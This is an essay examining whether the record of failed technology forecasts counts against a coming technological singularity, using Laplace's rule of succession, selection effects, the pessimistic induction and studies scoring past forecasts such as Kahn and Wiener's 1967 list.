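# Failed technology forecasts as an argument against a technological singularity

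## The argument from failed forecasts and what it is aimed at

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report on the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by machines smarter than people, becomes too fast to foresee or control. For a feature called "Tech Luminaries Address Singularity", the editors asked scientists and technologists whether and when it would occur. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, answered "Never, ever". He saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", and wrote that being able to visualize a future "is not evidence that it is likely or even possible". His examples were five futuristic fantasies from his childhood that had never arrived: cities under domes, cities under the sea, commuting by jet pack, mile-high towers and nuclear-powered cars. He added that raw processing power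 does not solve every problem.

Most of the people the magazine asked shared his doubt, at least about timing. A blog post from that May, Science Fiction Biology's *The Singularity* (2008), names ten of them, including Gordon Moore of Intel and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and reports that only three expected a singularity within 70 years. Other sceptics in the issue based their objections on the state of a particular science. The science writer John Horgan, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), objected that neuroscientists still had no idea how a brain produces a conscious mind. The physicist Richard Jones compared the gap between existing nanotechnology and the singularity's swarms of tiny robots to the gap between a horse and buggy and a spaceship.

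Pinker's list concerns the record of people who picture the future, not brains or robots, so anyone can use it without knowing much about computers, and many people have. The popular version usually adds the flying car, which Pinker did not mention in 2008. SelfAwarePatterns' *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019) includes the question "Where is my flying car?" before turning to the promises of AI researchers. The general form is the track-record argument, the inference that this prediction will probably fail because past technology predictions mostly failed.

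### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil claimed

The word "singularity" covers several claims, and an argument against one may not apply to another. The oldest of the three standard versions comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. Later critics have worked on a gap in his reasoning. The process continues only if each improvement makes at least one further improvement possible, on average. If the difficulty of the next improvement grows faster than the machines'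 intelligence, the process dies out.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name and its association with unpredictability. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence by one of four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. He argued that once such entities drive progress, it becomes "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and the old models of human affairs no longer work. He thought fast progress without superhuman minds would bring only a glut of technical riches, not a singularity.

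Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, reached a similar conclusion by extending trends. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he argued that information technology improves exponentially and that people will merge with it. His later book restates the forecast, as quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*: "We will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045." Kurzweil predicts steadier progress than Vinge does, and his forecast depends more on the assumption that a trend will continue. A record of failed extrapolations would therefore weaken Kurzweil's argument more than Good's, which does not extrapolate from a trend.

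People have since used the word "singularity" more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity", while also describing a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Such a claim is hard to check, and it isn't what Pinker was denying in 2008.

### Possible, going to happen, going to happen by a date

Within any of these versions, a critic can deny three different things: that a singularity is possible, that one will happen, or that one will happen by a given date. Vinge's essay makes all three claims and defends them separately. He was fairly open to the idea that a singularity is impossible. He cited Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against thinking machines, and he reported a minority view that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe, in which case the hardware of 1992 might have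 fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If any of this was right, he wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". But he had almost no doubt that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because every advance in automation gives an economic or military edge to whoever makes it. He said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) kept those dates.

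The three claims are nested. An event that happens by 2030 happens, and an event that happens was possible, so

$$P(\text{by a date}) \le P(\text{ever}) \le P(\text{possible}).$$

A person can reject every published date for a singularity and still think one will probably happen eventually, but a proof that a singularity is impossible would rule out every date. In a chapter written with Anna Salamon, Muehlhauser (2012) similarly separated the chance that people create human-level AI before 2100 from the chance that vastly superhuman AI follows once they have. They also warn against detailed stories about the future, since a story with many steps can be improbable even when each step is probable.

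Pinker's "never, ever" means that a singularity will not happen. It does not have to mean that one is impossible, and his later writing suggests he did not intend that. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) granted that nothing in principle stops people from building a machine that matches and then outdoes the human mind. He thought it unlikely in practice because nobody would sustain the effort, since a machine can pay for itself by driving a car or predicting an epidemic without doing everything else a human mind does. This is a direct disagreement with Vinge about incentives, and failed forecasts such as underwater cities have little bearing on it.

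### Two readings of Pinker's list

On a modest reading, the list illustrates the sentence before it. People vividly pictured domed cities that never arrived, so how vividly we can picture a future is a poor guide to whether it will happen. This seems plainly right. It removes one bad reason for believing in a singularity but doesn't affect any good reasons there may be.

On the strong reading, the list is evidence that the singularity probably won't happen, because the other predicted futures didn't. This is the track-record argument, and most people who repeat the list seem to mean it this way.

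Pinker's 2008 text supports the modest reading. The sentence about visualizing a future states the point, and the examples after it illustrate it. But the modest point cannot justify Pinker's "Never, ever", because showing that a belief lacks one kind of support does not show that the belief is false. A reader who wants the list to justify "never" has to add the strong reading to Pinker's text.

His other essays pull in both directions. In an earlier piece, which the Foresight Institute's *MIT psychologist vs frightening predictions* excerpts, he suggested that public unease "may" consign genetic engineering of the human brain to the fate of the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner. Here the failed gadget stands for something that could happen to a technology, with no claim that it usually does. Pinker (2009), in *If You Insist*, came closer to the strong reading. He had "little faith in anyone's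 ability to predict what will change everything", and he gave as his reason the many "confident predictions of technological revolutions that never happened". Even so, his conclusion was distrust of prediction in general, which is a different thing from a low probability for one event. (He then offered a prediction of his own, about personal genomics, and closed with "But then again, maybe not.")

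The description of these technologies changes from essay to essay. The 2008 essay called domed cities and nuclear-powered cars "fantasies", while the 2009 essay called them "confident predictions". The 2015 essay said that "experts" had heralded nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities as imminent. In 2009 Pinker also counted the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a source of things that people "were supposed to have" by then.

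A forecast is a claim that something will happen, definite enough to be judged true or false later. A picture of the future without such a claim is a fantasy, and it cannot fail as a forecast because its maker never committed to anything. An illustrator who drew a domed city for a magazine cover may have believed in it, or may only have been trying to meet a deadline. Vinge, by contrast, took care to make a forecast. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and Vinge responded by naming calendar years, because the date meant by "within thirty years" could change depending on when someone read it.

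A forecast whose date is still in the future has not failed either. In 2010 *Wired* ran a cover story on futures that did not happen. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The futures that don't need us, that didn't happen* (2010), the story included the singularity, along with designer babies and personalized medicine. Vinge's window then had twenty years left, and Kurzweil's date was thirty-five years away.

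### The strong reading in four premises

Laid out in full, the strong reading runs like this:

1. Most of the future technologies that people imagined or predicted failed to arrive.
2. A singularity is a prediction of the same kind.
3. What held of the past cases will hold of the next one.
4. No other evidence about a singularity changes the result.

Therefore a singularity will probably not arrive.

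Suppose someone collected a hundred past predictions and found that ten came true, a hit rate of 10 per cent. If the prediction of a singularity belongs with those hundred, and if future predictions come true at the same rate as past ones, then 10 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate of its probability. The fourth premise makes that starting estimate final. Without it, a person could accept the 10 per cent and then raise or lower it after looking at what computers are doing.

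Each premise can fail independently of the others. The premise about past technologies rests on a count, and the result depends on whether fantasies are included. Including magazine covers and films makes it easy to show that most failed, but Vinge's dated forecast is hardly the same kind of thing. The comparison is better if only forecasts are counted, though someone then has to measure the failure rate. An argument that counts fantasies in its first premise but treats the singularity as a forecast in its second equivocates between the two.

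It would be unfair to attribute the fourth premise to Pinker, because the list of failed forecasts is only one part of his position. In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he argued that intelligence is a collection of separate skills rather than an all-purpose power, and that a machine has to learn about the world at the speed at which events unfold. He may be wrong, but these arguments concern AI directly.

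### Refuting a prediction and lowering its probability

Evidence can refute a prediction or it can make the prediction less probable, and sceptics and believers often talk past each other because they mix the two up. Write $S$ for "a singularity will happen" and $E$ for some piece of evidence. $E$ refutes $S$ when the two cannot both be true, that is, when $P(E \mid S) = 0$. $E$ lowers the probability of $S$ when $E$ is less likely if $S$ is true than if $S$ is false:

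$$P(E \mid S) < P(E \mid \text{not } S).$$

A dated forecast is simple to refute. If 2031 begins and no greater-than-human intelligence exists, the claim that it would exist by 2030 is false. An undated claim remains open no matter how many years pass. Refuting it would take a proof that a singularity cannot happen, based for instance on a physical limit that stops machines well short of human ability, or on a sound version of Penrose's argument. The absence of underwater cities is not such a proof, because a world without them could still contain machines that design better machines.

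Lowering the probability of a singularity is a more modest result, but often a useful one. Someone who thinks a singularity is as likely as not might learn of evidence that is half as probable if one is coming as it is if one is not. Her odds would move from 1:1 to 1:2, and her probability would fall from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent. Further evidence could lower it again or raise it. A record of failed forecasts could lower her probability in this way, provided that the record is less probable if a singularity is coming than if one is not. Whether it is, and by how much, depends on how the record was compiled.

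Good was a Bayesian, someone who starts from a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. According to a biographical account on Gizmodo, he assigned a small positive probability to the existence of God, because if he had assigned zero, no evidence could have changed his mind, not even God's appearance. Taken literally, Pinker's "Never, ever" means zero probability, though he probably meant it as emphasis.

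### Cowen, Aaronson and Friedman

Other arguments from the record are more careful than the list. Holden Karnofsky, while co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. He reported that a common reaction was to ask, as the economist Tyler Cowen did, "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" Cowen added that one should not pick only thinkers famous for getting big things right. The same caution applies to picking famous failures. Karnofsky explained that even a critic who can find no particular weakness in the arguments about AI might doubt that anyone can say anything meaningful about the long-run future. This is the most candid form of the fourth premise, because the critic sets the specific arguments aside while admitting to having no answer to them.

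In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether any prediction about the 21st century made before 1950 does not seem quaint now. He concluded only that the lack of a decisive counterargument to a singularity counts for less the further ahead the prediction reaches. He applied the same rule to quantum computing, his own field.

In a 2018 essay for Cato Unbound, the economist David Friedman used failed forecasts against the opposite claim, that human-level AI is far off. He was answering Ryan Calo, who had put machines that match all of human cognition somewhere between a century and infinity away. Friedman pointed out that shortly before AlphaGo beat a human champion at Go, experts had thought such a program was at least five to ten years off. He also cited failed predictions from the 1960s, when a broad consensus expected population growth to deepen poverty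 and Paul Ehrlich forecast mass famine. He concluded that a confident prediction a century ahead on any such subject is "worth very nearly nothing". He agreed with Calo that human-level AI was unlikely within a decade or two, and he expected computers about as powerful as a brain within a few decades if hardware kept improving at its current rate. He considered the program to run on them a larger unknown, since it might come next week, next century or never.

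Friedman starts from the same sort of record as the strong reading but ends up uncertain, because he counts predictions that something would not happen along with predictions that it would. Pinker conceded this point in 2015, when he wrote that experts had also "comically dismissed" advances that soon arrived and that the record "cuts both ways". To conclude "probably not" from the record, a sceptic has to show that predictions that something will arrive fail more often than predictions that it won't, and a list of only things that never arrived cannot show this.

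## What a list of failures can and cannot show

The third premise of the track-record argument is that what was true of past cases will be true of the next one. This can mean that the next prediction is certain to fail, or only that past failures make it less likely to come true. The first version is easy to refute. The second is reasonable and can be stated as a formula, but whether a list like Pinker's is useful in that formula depends mostly on how the list was compiled.

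### No number of failures proves the next one

Premises entail a conclusion when no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives a stricter condition, stated in terms of every way of interpreting the non-logical words.) Premises about past forecasts never entail that the next forecast will fail, because five thousand forecasts could fail and the next one could still come true.

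Some imagined technologies do arrive, so a sceptic can't get from a list of failed forecasts to the failure of a singularity by adding a general law that none ever do. A single counterexample refutes that law, and counterexamples are easy to find. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post about past technology predictions, offers "A Logic Named Joe", a 1946 story in which Murray Leinster described networked home computers and something like a search engine. Another commenter replies that the pulp magazines printed so many stories that one can find a match for almost any later invention. That is a good reason not to credit Leinster with a forecast, but the law is still false because he did imagine the technology.

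Probably no sceptic believes the law when it is stated this bluntly. But a sceptic would need a premise this strong to justify a literal "Never, ever" from the record alone.

### Laplace's rule of succession

In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much a run of past cases should affect expectations about the next one. If an experiment has succeeded $s$ times in $n$ trials, his rule of succession puts the probability of success on the next trial at

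$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, sets out what the rule assumes. There is some fixed but unknown success rate $p$. Before any trials, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Given $p$, the trials are independent of each other, so only the number of successes matters and their order does not. The probability of the observed results is then proportional to $p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$, and averaging $p$ with these weights gives the rule:

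$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{s+1}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}=\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Pinker's 2008 list has five entries and no successes. If we treat the entries as five trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next prediction a $1/7$ chance of coming true, or about 14 per cent. Researchers have made real counts of forecasts, but suppose for illustration that 45 out of 100 came true. The rule would then give $46/102$, or about 45 per cent.

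With only five cases, the answer depends heavily on what a person assumed beforehand, but this dependence nearly disappears with a hundred. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives every imagined technology a $1/2$ chance of success, which is generous. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects to the rule's assumption that all success rates are equally likely, because many real processes rarely succeed, and a person who knows this should treat a rate near zero as more likely than a rate near 35 per cent. A common alternative, due to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1. After five failures it gives about 8 per cent, against 14 for Laplace's rule. After 45 successes in a hundred trials, the two methods agree to within a tenth of a percentage point.

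Even when the rule makes the next failure likely, it gives much less support to the claim that every prediction fails. The philosopher C. D. Broad worked this out in 1918 for balls in an urn. If the urn holds $N$ balls and the first $m$ drawn are all black, the probability that the whole urn is black is $(m+1)/(N+1)$. If the first five of a hundred predictions fail, the next one fails with probability $6/7$, about 86 per cent, but all hundred fail with probability only $6/101$, about 6 per cent. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a replacement rule that gives universal claims a higher probability. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, consider it closer to common sense.

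Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. He took history to go back five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that one could bet 1,826,214 to one on the sun's rising tomorrow. According to Wikipedia's *Rule of succession*, he added that the number is far greater for a person who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Laplace meant the rule for someone who knows only the count. Applying the rule alone to a singularity therefore requires the fourth premise of the track-record argument, that no other evidence changes the result.

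It is also unclear what counts as a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. From the same data, one treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of a quiet next decade at $2/3$, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets $11/21$, about 52 per cent. The failed forecast of flying cars could likewise count once, once for each author who predicted them, or once for each year in which they did not appear.

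### Related forecasts

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and predictions about technology often aren't. If nuclear-powered cars and nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners both needed a small, safe, cheap reactor, the lack of one would stop both. Someone who knew that the cars had failed would learn very little from the failure of the vacuum cleaners. Domed cities and underwater cities are also closely related, since both would require people to pay to live in a sealed enclosure.

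In the extreme case, five forecasts that must all come true or all fail amount to one trial. Zero successes in one trial gives an estimate of $1/3$, compared with $1/7$ for zero in five. If the five fall into two independent groups, the estimate is $1/4$.

A larger count has a different problem if its forecasts are not independent. Suppose the hundred forecasts with 45 successes were twenty groups of five, and the forecasts in each group all succeeded or failed together. The record is then nine successes in twenty, and the rule still gives about 45 per cent. But the uncertainty about the underlying rate has doubled, from a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points to about 10.

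*On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (Saatsi, 2005) retells the philosopher Marc Lange's example of how a large number can mislead. A new director joins a board of ten and learns that its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. All 240 changes may have happened in one seat while the other nine directors stayed, so the total doesn't show that most of the board will soon be gone. Similarly, a hundred failed predictions of jet packs, flying cars and helicopter commuting could be one idea failing a hundred times, in which case they would be little evidence about predictions in medicine or computing.

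### How somebody chose the examples

A list of failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks because the failures are not fully independent of each other. The way people usually choose the examples can also make the list worthless as evidence of how often forecasts come true.

Suppose that either 5 per cent or 45 per cent of technology forecasts come true. A researcher draws five forecasts at random and finds that all five failed. If the hit rate is 5 per cent, the probability of this result is $0.95^5$, or about 77 per cent. If the hit rate is 45 per cent, the probability is $0.55^5$, or about 5 per cent. The result is therefore about 15 times as likely under the lower rate, a likelihood ratio of about 15. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 94 per cent confident in the lower one.

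Suppose somebody searches a pool of a hundred forecasts for failures and brings back five. The low view implies that the pool contains about 95 failures, and the high view about 55, so the search is practically certain to succeed either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the five failures give the undecided person no reason to favor either view.

| What a person learns | Probability if 5% come true | Probability if 45% come true | Likelihood ratio |
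|---|---|---|---|
| Five forecasts drawn at random all failed | 77% | 5% | 15 to 1 for the low rate |
| Someone searched a large pool and found five failures | about 100% | about 100% | 1 to 1 |
| Five forecasts drawn at random all came true | 0.00003% | 1.8% | 59,049 to 1 for the high rate |
| Someone searched a large pool and found five successes | about 100% | about 100% | 1 to 1 |

Even mild selection has this effect. If someone draws ten forecasts at random and mentions five failures among them, leaving out how the rest did, the ratio falls from 15 to about 1.4.

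Sevilla and Erdil apply the same principle to pandemics. Wikipedia's list of epidemics includes three that killed more than 3 per cent of the world's population, starting with the Antonine Plague in the second century. An analyst who starts the period at that plague is certain to find at least one pandemic in it. Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving the first plague out of the count because "an event of probability 1 carries no information".

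Pinker listed only futures predicted in his childhood that never arrived. That is reasonable if he meant them as illustrations, but the list can't be used to estimate how often forecasts come true.

Enthusiasts also have lists, of predictions that came true and of experts who wrongly said something couldn't be done, and the last row of the table applies to these too. The one small difference is that a small pool of forecasts may contain too few successes to fill a list. If only 5 per cent of forecasts come true, a pool of a hundred will contain five or more successes only about 56 per cent of the time, so finding five is weak evidence for a higher rate, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. In a pool of several thousand, even this evidence disappears, and compilers of such lists rarely know how large their pool was.

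The cure is to pick the forecasts before looking at how they turned out, or to count all the forecasts in some fixed source.

### Forecasts without dates

Forecasts with no date make it hard to count every forecast in a source as a success or a failure. "People will live under the sea someday" can't be proved false, because it could still happen later. The opposite is true of "People will never live under the sea", which can be proved false but never proved true, however long we wait.

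This distorts any count that includes both "someday" and "never" claims. If someone scores only the undated claims that events have settled, every "someday" will be a hit and every "never" a miss, no matter how technology develops. If she instead scores each unfulfilled "someday" as a failure, she treats "not yet" as "no", and the same list would score better if she waited fifty years.

The philosopher Larry Laudan criticized a claim of this type in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Some of his opponents in a debate about scientific progress held that every branch of science eventually matures, after which each new theory preserves the relations found in the old one. Laudan objected that no historical observation could refute this, because even if no science had matured yet, they could say that every science eventually would.

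An undated "never" is riskier. In 1823 Jean-Louis Prevost and Jean-Baptiste Dumas wrote that their failed attempts to isolate the colouring matter of blood gave them "almost the certainty that one will never be able to find it". Forty years later chemists had isolated haemoglobin and analysed it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. Prevost and Dumas based their prediction on failures at the very task in question, which is better evidence than failed forecasts of underwater cities can provide about computers. Pinker's "Never, ever" carries the same risk, since a singularity in 2200 would refute it.

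A missed date refutes the dated forecast and nothing else. What it does to the undated claim behind the forecast depends on how much of the probability lay before the date. Take someone who thinks that a singularity is as likely as not to happen eventually, and who puts 40 per cent of that chance before 2030. If 2030 passes without one, her probability that it will ever happen falls from 50 per cent to

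$$\frac{0.5\times 0.6}{0.5\times 0.6+0.5}=37.5\ \text{per cent}.$$

Someone who gave a singularity a 50 per cent chance, with 90 per cent of that chance falling before 2030, would lower her estimate to about 9 per cent if 2030 passed without one. Vinge said he would be surprised by a singularity after 2030, so an uneventful 2030 would count heavily against his overall view. It would matter much less to someone who never expected a singularity this century.

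A long wait can also be evidence when nobody has predicted a date. Sevilla and Erdil derive a version of Laplace's rule that gives the same answer whether a person counts in days or decades. If something has not happened in $T$ years of watching, the probability that it won't happen in the next $t$ years is $T/(T+t)$. The chance that it happens in the next 20 years is therefore 50 per cent after 20 years of waiting and 25 per cent after 60. They warn that the formula does badly where there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait, as there is for many ambitious technologies.

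Missed dates may reflect forecasters' poor timing more than a poor grasp of what is possible. *Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impression, after reading many old predictions, that futurists were much better at predicting what would be feasible than when it would arrive, though the post notes that nobody had done a systematic survey. It also reports that futurists were poor at telling which feasible inventions would make commercial sense, so a forecast of widespread use is quite likely to fail even if it is right about feasibility.

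### The same argument about scientific theories

Philosophers have argued over a very similar inference for more than a century. In 1895 the French critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt because it had promised to change the world and had not done so. The physiologist Charles Richet replied that science had made no promises and had changed the world anyway, citing railways and the electric battery among other examples.

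The modern debate starts with a 1981 paper in which Laudan listed a dozen theories that had once explained and predicted well, including the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the caloric theory of heat and the aether theories of light. By present standards, their central terms refer to nothing. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose terms do refer, there were half a dozen whose terms don't. Many readers have concluded that today's successful theories are probably false too, an argument philosophers call the pessimistic induction. If six of every seven successful theories were false in the past, by this reasoning a present one has about a $1/7$ chance of being true.

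Saatsi thinks Laudan was arguing for something narrower. If success were a reliable sign of truth, most of today's successful theories would be true. Most past theories conflict with today's, so most past theories would be false. But many of them were successful, so success is not a reliable sign of truth. This argument involves no prediction about today's theories, and its conclusion could hold even if all of them were true. The two ways of reading Laudan correspond closely to the two ways of reading Pinker. We can use a list of cases to refute a supposed link between success and truth, or between being easy to picture and being likely, without predicting anything about the next case.

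Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that the pessimistic induction fails even if its history is right, because it neglects base rates. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explain the mistake with a medical test that catches everyone who has a disease and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those who don't. If one person in a thousand has the disease, about 51 in a thousand test positive and only one of them is ill. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 2 per cent chance of being ill, even though the test is fairly accurate, because the disease is so rare.

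Success might be an imperfect test of whether a theory is true. If all true theories succeed, along with 5 per cent of false ones, and one theory in fifty is true, then a successful theory has about a 29 per cent chance of being true. If half the theories in some later period are true, that chance rises to about 95 per cent. So a long list of successful but false theories may show only that true theories used to be rare.

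The same point applies to forecasts, with support such as a working prototype or expert backing in place of success. A record of well-supported forecasts that failed could mean that such support is weak evidence. It could also mean that few forecasts from that period had any chance of coming true, in which case equally good support might be strong evidence in a period when more forecasts were sound. A sceptic who applies the old failure rate to the next forecast has to assume that the share of sound forecasts has stayed about the same. Magnus and Callender compare this to pouring half the balls from an urn into a second urn and then sampling only from the second. Even random draws from the second urn are no guide to the first unless the two have the same mix. A fair sample of past forecasts has the same limitation, since it cannot include any future ones.

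The mix may not be constant. According to a commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, summarising Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*, most predictions have failed, but those made around 1900 did far better than those made between 1950 and 1970. This claim is second-hand and would need checking against real counts. If it is right, the futures predicted in Pinker's childhood come from an unusually bad period for forecasting.

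This gives little support to believers in a singularity. Lewis shows that the old rate may not apply, but not that the new one is higher, and anyone who says that this time is different has to explain how. Saatsi also doubts that the pool in Lewis's argument is well defined. Nobody can say whether its false and unsuccessful theories should include only those that eminent scientists proposed, everything published in a journal, or more. Forecasts have the same problem, and the choice of comparison class can change the answer a lot.

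Moti Mizrahi tried to replace Laudan's list with a random sample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from various sources and drew 40 at random. Scientists had abandoned 15 per cent of these theories, were still debating 12 per cent, and accepted 72 per cent. Accepted theories may still be false, and 40 is a small sample. Still, the result changed from "mostly false" to "mostly accepted" when the cases were drawn at random, which is about what one would expect if Laudan's list had been selected for failures.

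Magnus and Callender conclude that philosophers should give up "wholesale" arguments about all theories at once and look at "retail" evidence about particular ones. Physicists settled whether atoms exist by looking at Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, rather than by asking how atomic theories had usually fared. Magnus and Callender's advice may go too far for forecasting, where a base rate is often the best starting point available. But it does give forecasters a reason not to rely on the base rate alone. A probability of a singularity based on the record of old forecasts should be open to change as people learn how AI systems improve.

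### "Imaginable, therefore likely"

A list selected for its failures is not a reliable sample, but a counterexample is valid however it was found. Pinker's list therefore still supports the modest conclusion that a future isn't likely just because people can picture it clearly. A defender could reply that likely things sometimes fail to happen, and that clearly pictured futures usually do arrive. She would then need to know how often such futures arrive, which she can't learn from how clearly she pictures a singularity.

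Arithmetic leads to the same conclusion without historical examples. A year 2100 in which most people live under the sea is about as easy to picture as one in which most people live under domes on land. The two futures exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. A person could picture ten such futures, each incompatible with the rest, and at most one of them could be more likely than not.

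## How often technology forecasts come true when all are counted

Several researchers have taken all the forecasts in a fixed source, or all they could judge, and checked whether each came true, which a list like Pinker's does not do. They found hit rates from 3 per cent to 76 per cent, so the first premise of the track-record argument, that most predicted technologies failed to arrive, holds for some collections of forecasts and not for others. Much of the spread comes from the scorers' rules for what counts as a success.

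### Two counts of just under half

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. People with general technical expertise did at most slightly better than others, and expertise in the particular field made no difference.

Wise also found no significant difference in how often predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same were wrong. A sceptic would need such a difference to conclude from the record that a singularity probably won't happen, so Wise's sample doesn't support that conclusion. He did find that people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less well than the technologies themselves. That counts somewhat against forecasts of a singularity, because Vinge's claim that the old models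 of human affairs will stop working is about effects.

The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, which names a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds to grade all hundred. Because Kahn and Wiener fixed the list 33 years before the deadline, nobody could pick items by how they turned out.

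The judges independently graded each forecast on a five-point scale: 1 ("Bingo") for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 ("Okay") for a good one that had come true, 3 for "Not Yet", 4 for "Oops", and 5 for "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" Albright averaged the grades for each forecast and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent of the forecasts met this standard. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining, which are similar to Pinker's example of nuclear-powered cars.

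Albright's rule is fairly strict. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. The judges also differed a lot over how many of the innovations had happened. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts direct to the home, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Another panel might have arrived at 40 or 55 per cent.

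Accuracy also varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, and about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication were accurate, against 50 per cent or less in every other field. A hundred forecasts in nine fields average about eleven per field, so the 80 per cent figure may be based on only a dozen or so. Albright suggests that computing power was already rising steadily in 1967 while its cost fell, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

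### What Kahn and Wiener expected

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 per cent of the innovations on their list to come true. They wrote that for each item "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and added, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." On this reading, a hit rate of 45 per cent fell far short of what they expected, though it would have been reasonable if they had given each innovation an even chance.

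Muehlhauser rejects a weaker reading of this remark, in which they agreed only that 90 to 95 of the items had "a great likelihood" of arriving, which might mean anything from 65 to 90 per cent. He points out that the book next lists 25 "less likely" innovations and calls them "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, each of the original hundred must have had a probability above 83 per cent.

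Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either interpretation. On the weaker one, 90 innovations with a 65 per cent chance each should have produced 58 or 59 successes, not counting the other ten, but the actual number was about 45. On the stronger one, they were wrong about half of the things they were nearly sure of. Muehlhauser cites a review of experiments in which untrained people answered general-knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty. When they said they were 90 per cent sure, they were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Their calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, was poor but much better than Kahn and Wiener's.

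In their defence, the authors denied that the book was an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser finds hundreds of statements in it that are hard to read any other way. Also, if many of the hundred forecasts were related, a few shared causes could account for a large part of the failures.

I think this is still the most useful evidence for a sceptic in any of these studies. Kahn and Wiener were well informed and had a large research institute behind them, yet the forecasts they called "very likely" came true about half the time. The force of this evidence doesn't depend on their list being full of silly ideas. Their record is a reason to doubt Vinge's near-certainty that a singularity will happen if it can. But correcting a 95 per cent forecast in line with that record lowers it to about 50 per cent, which is far from ruling a singularity out.

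### The 76 per cent and the 37 per cent

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, mentions two further papers, which report overall accuracy rates of 76 and 37 per cent for the forecasts they examined. The higher rate comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described the military technology of 2020, and chose five: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on the science of future weapons, the papers of an Army study project, and a war novel by an intelligence officer. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare from these sources, including a few predictions that something would not be available.

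Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in the fields they knew, giving each forecast between four and ten grades. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit allowed. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. Albright found the same pattern in a different set of forecasts with different judges.

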